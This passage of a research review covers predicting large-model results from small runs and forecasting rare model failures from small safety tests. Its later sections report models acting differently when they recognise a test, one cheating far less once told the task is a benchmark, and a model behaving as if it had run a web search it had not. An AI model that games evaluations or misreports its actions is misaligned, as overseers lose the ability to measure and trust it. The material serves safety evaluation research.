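| 56 | 0.214 | 0.136 |

B is better in the end but overtakes A only after 12 units. If seven of the eight settings behave like A and one like B, B is in last place at the first cut, after 8 units, and is discarded. Splitting the same 192 units equally would train every setting for 24 units, and B would win easily.

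The general guarantee requires much longer runs than this example needs. The final losses differ by 0.10, so the guarantee requires every loss to be within 0.05 of its final value. B's loss is 2/t above its final value, so t must be above 40. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which A's loss is still below its final value while B's is above. Here both losses are above their final values, so the errors partly cancel and 12 units are enough.

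A team can't check the condition in advance, because it depends on the final losses and on how quickly each run approaches them. Jamieson and Talwalkar stress that even a run certain to converge may do so arbitrarily slowly. The team can therefore never be sure that the survivor is the best setting. If it repeats the procedure, doubling the budget each time, it will eventually reach a sufficient budget, but the results won't show when.

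### Hyperband

Successive halving leaves the team to decide whether to try many settings briefly or a few for longer. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, presented an algorithm of that name, which avoids committing to one answer by running successive halving several times, each with a different time for the first cut. Each repetition is called a bracket and starts with new, randomly chosen settings. By default, Hyperband keeps the best third at each cut instead of the best half. If the longest run allowed is 81 units, the algorithm gives five brackets:

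| Units before the first cut | Settings at the start | Settings kept for longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27 to 3 units, 9 to 9, 3 to 27, 1 to 81 |
| 3 | 34 | 11 to 9 units, 3 to 27, 1 to 81 |
| 9 | 15 | 5 to 27 units, 1 to 81 |
| 27 | 8 | 2 to 81 units |
| 81 | 5 | no cuts |

Each bracket uses at most about 405 units. The last one trains five random settings in full, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the losses develop.

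This only partly protects slow starters. If most settings behave like A, the brackets that cut at 1, 3 and 9 units will discard any setting like B. Such a setting can win only in the last two brackets, which try 13 of the 143 settings. If one setting in 20 is like B, there is a 49% chance that those 13 include at least one.

Li and colleagues report that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods, which use the results of earlier runs to choose the next setting. The tests covered deep learning and older, kernel-based methods.

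### How often learning curves cross

A learning curve shows a model's performance against the amount of training data or time. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes one comparison in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. It also cites papers that suggest curves don't cross.

Many crossings between learning curves do little harm. *PASHA* (2022), which presents another method for stopping training runs early, examined the learning curves of 256 randomly chosen neural-network designs. The three best designs often swapped places during training, but they were so close that any of them would have been a good choice. Among the other designs, irregular curves were rare.

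*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error rates of more than 20 standard learning algorithms change with the amount of training data. Its main analysis used 72 datasets, with 25 random splits of each. About 14% of the learning curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose with more data somewhere along the curve or that the improvement did not slow steadily. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for simple neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine.

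A and B in the example above are both well-behaved and still cross, so that 14% is not the rate at which early cuts go wrong. Yan and colleagues therefore also ran successive halving on two groups of five algorithms, using the amount of training data as the resource. It almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely crossed. It did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed, and the error of its choice was further from the lowest possible. All the algorithms used default settings, and they did not test whether tuning would make the curves better behaved.

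### Small language models as stand-ins for large ones

Data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small models to choose the training data for a large one, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). To measure how well this works, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, combining 25 *data recipes* (training corpora that differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates) with 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The models had from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each pair of recipes, the researchers checked whether the one that gave a small model higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks also did so at 1 billion parameters.

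Results from models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80% of the 300 pairs, a Kendall's τ of about 0.6. Larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so a run at 150 million parameters took only about 2% as much compute as one at 1 billion.

Magnusson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from several small sizes and extrapolated them to the large one, which in principle can predict a crossing. None of the eight versions they tried beat simply ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of computing. The trends for different recipes appeared to cross often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. For some recipes, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on most tasks varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

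The choice of measure also matters. Small models solve so few problems on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP that ranking recipes by accuracy is little better than chance. Ranking them by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of recipes to about 80%, but it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Knowing that 80% of pairs are in the right order doesn't show how much a wrong choice costs. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated the worst case for a team that picks the best of K options on each task using a cheap stand-in for the real results. If the stand-in's correlation with the real results is r, that figure alone guarantees nothing unless

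1 − r² < 2.92/K

With 25 recipes, r must be above 0.94, and 10 of the 13 smaller model sizes in DataDecide don't meet this threshold. At 530 million parameters the correlation was 0.977, but Viola showed that a stand-in with that correlation could still pick the worst recipe on every task. This worst case allows any pattern of errors, including many that no real small model would produce, so it doesn't mean that results from small models are usually misleading.

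Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide trained every recipe with the same settings at a given size, whereas a company would tune the settings to the recipe it chose. They compared 23 recipes in more than 20,000 training runs and tuned the large model separately for each recipe. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and the large ones up to 1 billion. The Spearman correlation between the small models' ranking of the recipes and the large model's ranking was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at learning rates below 0.0001. (Spearman's measure, like Kendall's, is 1 when two rankings agree completely.)

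Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a single training step. The step lowers the loss by approximately

ηa − η²c/2

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction, and c measures how much the loss curves along the way. Suppose one recipe has a = 1.0 and c = 4, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 1. At η = 0.05, the first lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.039. At η = 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.12 and the second by 0.14, so the order flips. A very low learning rate makes the second term negligible, and the ranking then depends on the direction alone.

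Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This ranks the recipes better, but it leaves the models so undertrained that their losses can't be used to estimate the full-scale loss. The proof that the ranking holds at larger scale applies only to random-feature models, which are much simpler. The experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models.

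### Carrying settings over to a larger model

The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so the best value for a small model may be wrong for a large one. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published muTransfer, a rule for adjusting settings to a model's *width*, the number of units in each layer. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the width. Each unit in a layer 16 times as wide adds up 16 times as many inputs, so the same step can change its output about 16 times as much.

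muTransfer therefore divides the learning rate for those weights by 16, and makes matching changes to the starting weights and the output layer. The best learning rate, before this division, then stays about the same at every width. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the result for one with 6.7 billion. It outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost only 7% as much as the full training run.

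The theory covers width, but the evidence for depth and length of training was experimental. Settings that limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer reliably, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

Some failures don't appear in small runs. In 2023, Google researchers reported that the loss of a vision model with 22 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps, and that they had seen similar instability at about 8 billion. Some values in the model's attention layers had become extremely large, and normalising the inputs used to compute them solved the problem. Later that year, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this kind of instability in small models by raising the learning rate. A team that knows about the problem can therefore test for it with little compute, but a small run at an ordinary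 learning rate may not reveal it.

### AI agents that test ideas in small runs

AI agents now run this kind of search themselves. In a method called autoresearch, a language model edits training code, runs it for a fixed time and keeps the change only if the score improves. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) describes three campaigns of 24 experiments, with a limit of one hour per run. All three improved on their baselines, but the changes they kept did not carry over to different hardware. A faster chip completes more training steps in an hour, so different settings may do best.

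Published studies give no general figure for how often agents' gains hold at larger scale. The closest is DataDecide's 80%, which is for data recipes designed by people. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas that work in small experiments, did not test whether the best ideas transfer to larger scales. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical search methods beat language-model agents at tuning a small language model, but it compared them at only one fixed computing budget.

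Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent was designing a model to classify images. It started with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and later moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a model almost four times as large. Three of its earlier decisions turned out to be wrong after the move. The table gives the effect of each change on accuracy, in percentage points:

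| Change | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mixup (training on blends of two images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Adding label smoothing (making the target labels less certain) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Removing drop-path (skipping random parts of the network) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

All three techniques limit overfitting, like the settings that muTransfer could not reliably carry over. The dataset and model size changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agent had carried over its old choices and re-tested them only after a human told it to re-tune at the new scale. Safdar and Saadeldin do not report how many of the other changes would still have helped.

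In the last phase, the agent moved to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The agent's best change raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% in runs of 100 epochs (passes through the data). The team decided not to do the 300-epoch run, which would have taken a week of computing, so nobody knows whether the gain would have lasted.

Some of an agent's gains may be due to chance even at small scale. In the last 29 experiments of the CIFAR-10 agent's first phase, the changes it kept raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and at 95% accuracy the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so an agent that keeps every change that scores higher will keep some that improved only by chance.

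*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI research agents, describes an agent that was fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model scored 0.52 on 50 prompts, while the original model had scored 0.47 on the full set of 541. The standard error with 50 prompts is 0.07, so the apparent gain was well within the noise. When the agent switched to all 541 prompts, the gain disappeared, and the agent concluded that its training method was making the model worse.

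## Forecasting rare failures at deployment from a small test set

An agent that tests its work on 50 prompts gets a noisy score, but developers who test a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour often see no failures. They must still decide whether to release the model to users who will send it billions of queries.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all queries. The probability that n independent random queries produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures.

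If a model passes all 1,000 test queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 failures in a million queries. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 4%, because it also has to hold for failure rates near 50%, where the measured rate varies much more between samples than it does near zero.

Lowering the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Smaller tests can't reliably distinguish models with very different failure rates. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures if the failure rate is one in a million, and a 90% chance if it is one in 10,000. Over a billion queries, the first rate would produce about 1,000 failures and the second about 100,000.

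### Elicitation probabilities

The rule of three uses one yes-or-no result per query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the behaviour being tested its *elicitation probability*. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 will both almost always pass a test that samples one reply, but the first is 1,000 times more likely to fail.

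A model that rarely gives harmful replies when tested once per request can still give at least one to most requests when sampled many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B picked the most likely word at each step, each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference that the single-reply test had not shown.

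Sampling thousands of replies per query takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided it by writing one specific harmful reply and computing its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. This takes a single pass through the model, so they could check forecasts on 100,000 queries. But it understates the chance of a harmful reply because it ignores other wordings of the same information.

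### Extending the tail

A deployment has many more queries than a test, so some of them will probably have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. To forecast these higher probabilities, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, after rescaling, follows one of three distributions. They assume it is the Gumbel distribution, which means that the logarithm of the share of draws above a given value falls along a straight line once the value is high enough.

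They apply this to a score computed from the elicitation probability p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, so a line extrapolated on this scale can never predict a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the tail,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let ψₙ be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so

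−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Inverting the score formula converts ψₙ back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The solved equation in the preprint has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the same method and gives the plus sign.

The method finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these run from roughly the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose the elicitation probabilities at those two points are 0.0001 and 0.001. The scores are −2.220 and −1.933, and ln S falls from −4.605 to −6.908 between them. This gives a = −2.303/0.2877, or −8.0, and b = −22.4. Putting n = 10,000 into the formula gives a score of −1.645 and a probability of 0.0056. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 3/4:

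| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 |

With the preprint's sign, the same a and b would give the top 1-in-100 query a probability of 97%, when the measured value is 0.01%. The score has two logarithms because a straight line through ln p can predict probabilities above 100%. In this example, the probability rose tenfold between the two measured points, so the line would keep multiplying it by ten, reaching 100% at one query in a million and 1,000% at one in 10 million.

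Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the fitted line. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries, about 2% in their example of 100,000 queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, about one query in 800,000 would fail at least 5% of the time. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one reply. Although no single query in the example is likely to fail, the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 would produce about 0.5 failures on average, so the chance of at least one is about 40%.

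### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit information about it. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the worst-query risk in each deployment set from its test set and compared the forecast with the true value. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

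The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. It estimates the mean and spread from the whole test set, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

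The average error was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error in absolute terms was under 0.02. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000, while the baseline's stayed above 200.

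Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Here the 100,000 "queries" were system prompts, the instructions with which a company adapts a model to its product. The table shows average errors as factors:

| Forecast | Extending the tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-query risk | 50 | 240 |
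| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11 | 13,000 |

The baseline does worst on frequencies because a small error in the score produces a large error in the predicted frequency. In the worked example, changing the threshold's score by 0.29 changes the predicted frequency tenfold.

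The probability that Claude writes one exact sentence is a poor measure of whether it would help someone. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and in three cases out of four they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

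The forecasts were less useful for deciding whether to search for failures by generating many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. They picked the option that found the riskier query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### What ten points can determine

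Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten points give only a rough estimate of its slope, with a standard error of at least a third of the slope. In the worked example, the forecast for one query in 100,000 is 2%, but it would be 0.9% if the score rose a third more slowly with each tenfold increase in n, and 4% if it rose a third faster. For one query in a billion, the forecast is 29%, and the same changes would make it 11% or 50%.

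Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the fit is also biased. It assumes that 1 query in 1,001 would score above the highest of 1,000 test scores. The true fraction varies from test to test, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. The tenth-highest score has hardly any such error, so the fitted line rises too steeply on average and the forecast tends to be too high. This is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

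Other errors depend on the model. The forecast is too low if the true tail bends upwards from the line, as it does when extreme scores are more common than the Gumbel curve allows, and too high if the tail bends downwards. The most serious error comes from a kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that works 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about two. The forecast for the worst query would still be 2%, which is 15 times too low, and the error couldn't be detected from the test.

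Schwarzer and Niekum tested such forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to the top 50 of 250 prompts, and the forecast for a deployment eight times as large was about 60 times too low.

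Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance from the same instructions, so the queries probably varied less than those of real users. Their deployments were at most 900 times the size of the test, or 5,000 times in a separate check of aggregate risk. They argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, and new kinds of query could appear at each one. Checking such a forecast directly would require running the billion queries.

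Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of training inputs into a small test part and a large deployment part, forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error. The training only pushes risk scores down, to keep the model from matching its forecast by becoming riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst-case risk also fell. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. The method can make the highest scores easier to forecast only for kinds of failure that appear in the training inputs.

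### Measuring rare replies with fewer samples

Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which can be very small. If a query fails once in 10,000 replies, 500 samples will contain no failure 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues address this with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sample replies from that version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version fails in one reply out of ten, 500 samples contain about 50 failures. If each has a weight of about a thousandth, together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 samples, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

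The method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Angell and colleagues also fed the results into an extreme-value forecast, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested. But they also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query could change its elicitation probability by several powers of ten, so a single wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who phrase the same request differently.

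The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had earlier studied a simpler problem, estimating how often a particular rare token is a model's most likely next token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Both approaches need access to the model's internals or to exact token probabilities, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without such access and identifies the regions of possible prompts where the most severe behaviour occurs.

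### Whether models behave the same in tests

The rule of three and the tail forecast both assume that the test is a representative sample of deployment. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their main experiments by drawing the test and deployment queries from the same pool. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt queries to a model and that people may use new models in new ways.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Most of the cues were in the format, such as exam-style questions.

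Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six behaved safely less often in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose to them substantially improved their results, while describing it wrongly worsened them.

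Tests may therefore overstate the risk, but they may also understate it, because newer models may behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts an agent to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the tester added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

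Extrapolation cannot correct for this. Suppose the model in the worked example recognises the test and is ten times less likely to fail on each query. The two measured points become 0.00001 and 0.0001, which lie on a line as well as before. The forecast for one query in 100,000 is about 0.3% instead of 2%.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid artificial tests by replaying real conversations with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

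Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

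Replay makes the test realistic, but it still finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues set out to detect any new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of at least about 0.003%, the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations without a failure. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. The chance that it would appear is about 10%. Measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from their tail would keep the test realistic and also cover rarer failures, but it would require many replies per conversation or access to the model's probabilities.

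All these methods also need a grader that recognises failures. If a grader catches only half of them, 1,000 clean tests leave an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. For deception and other strategic misbehaviour, graders often depend on reading the model's written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.
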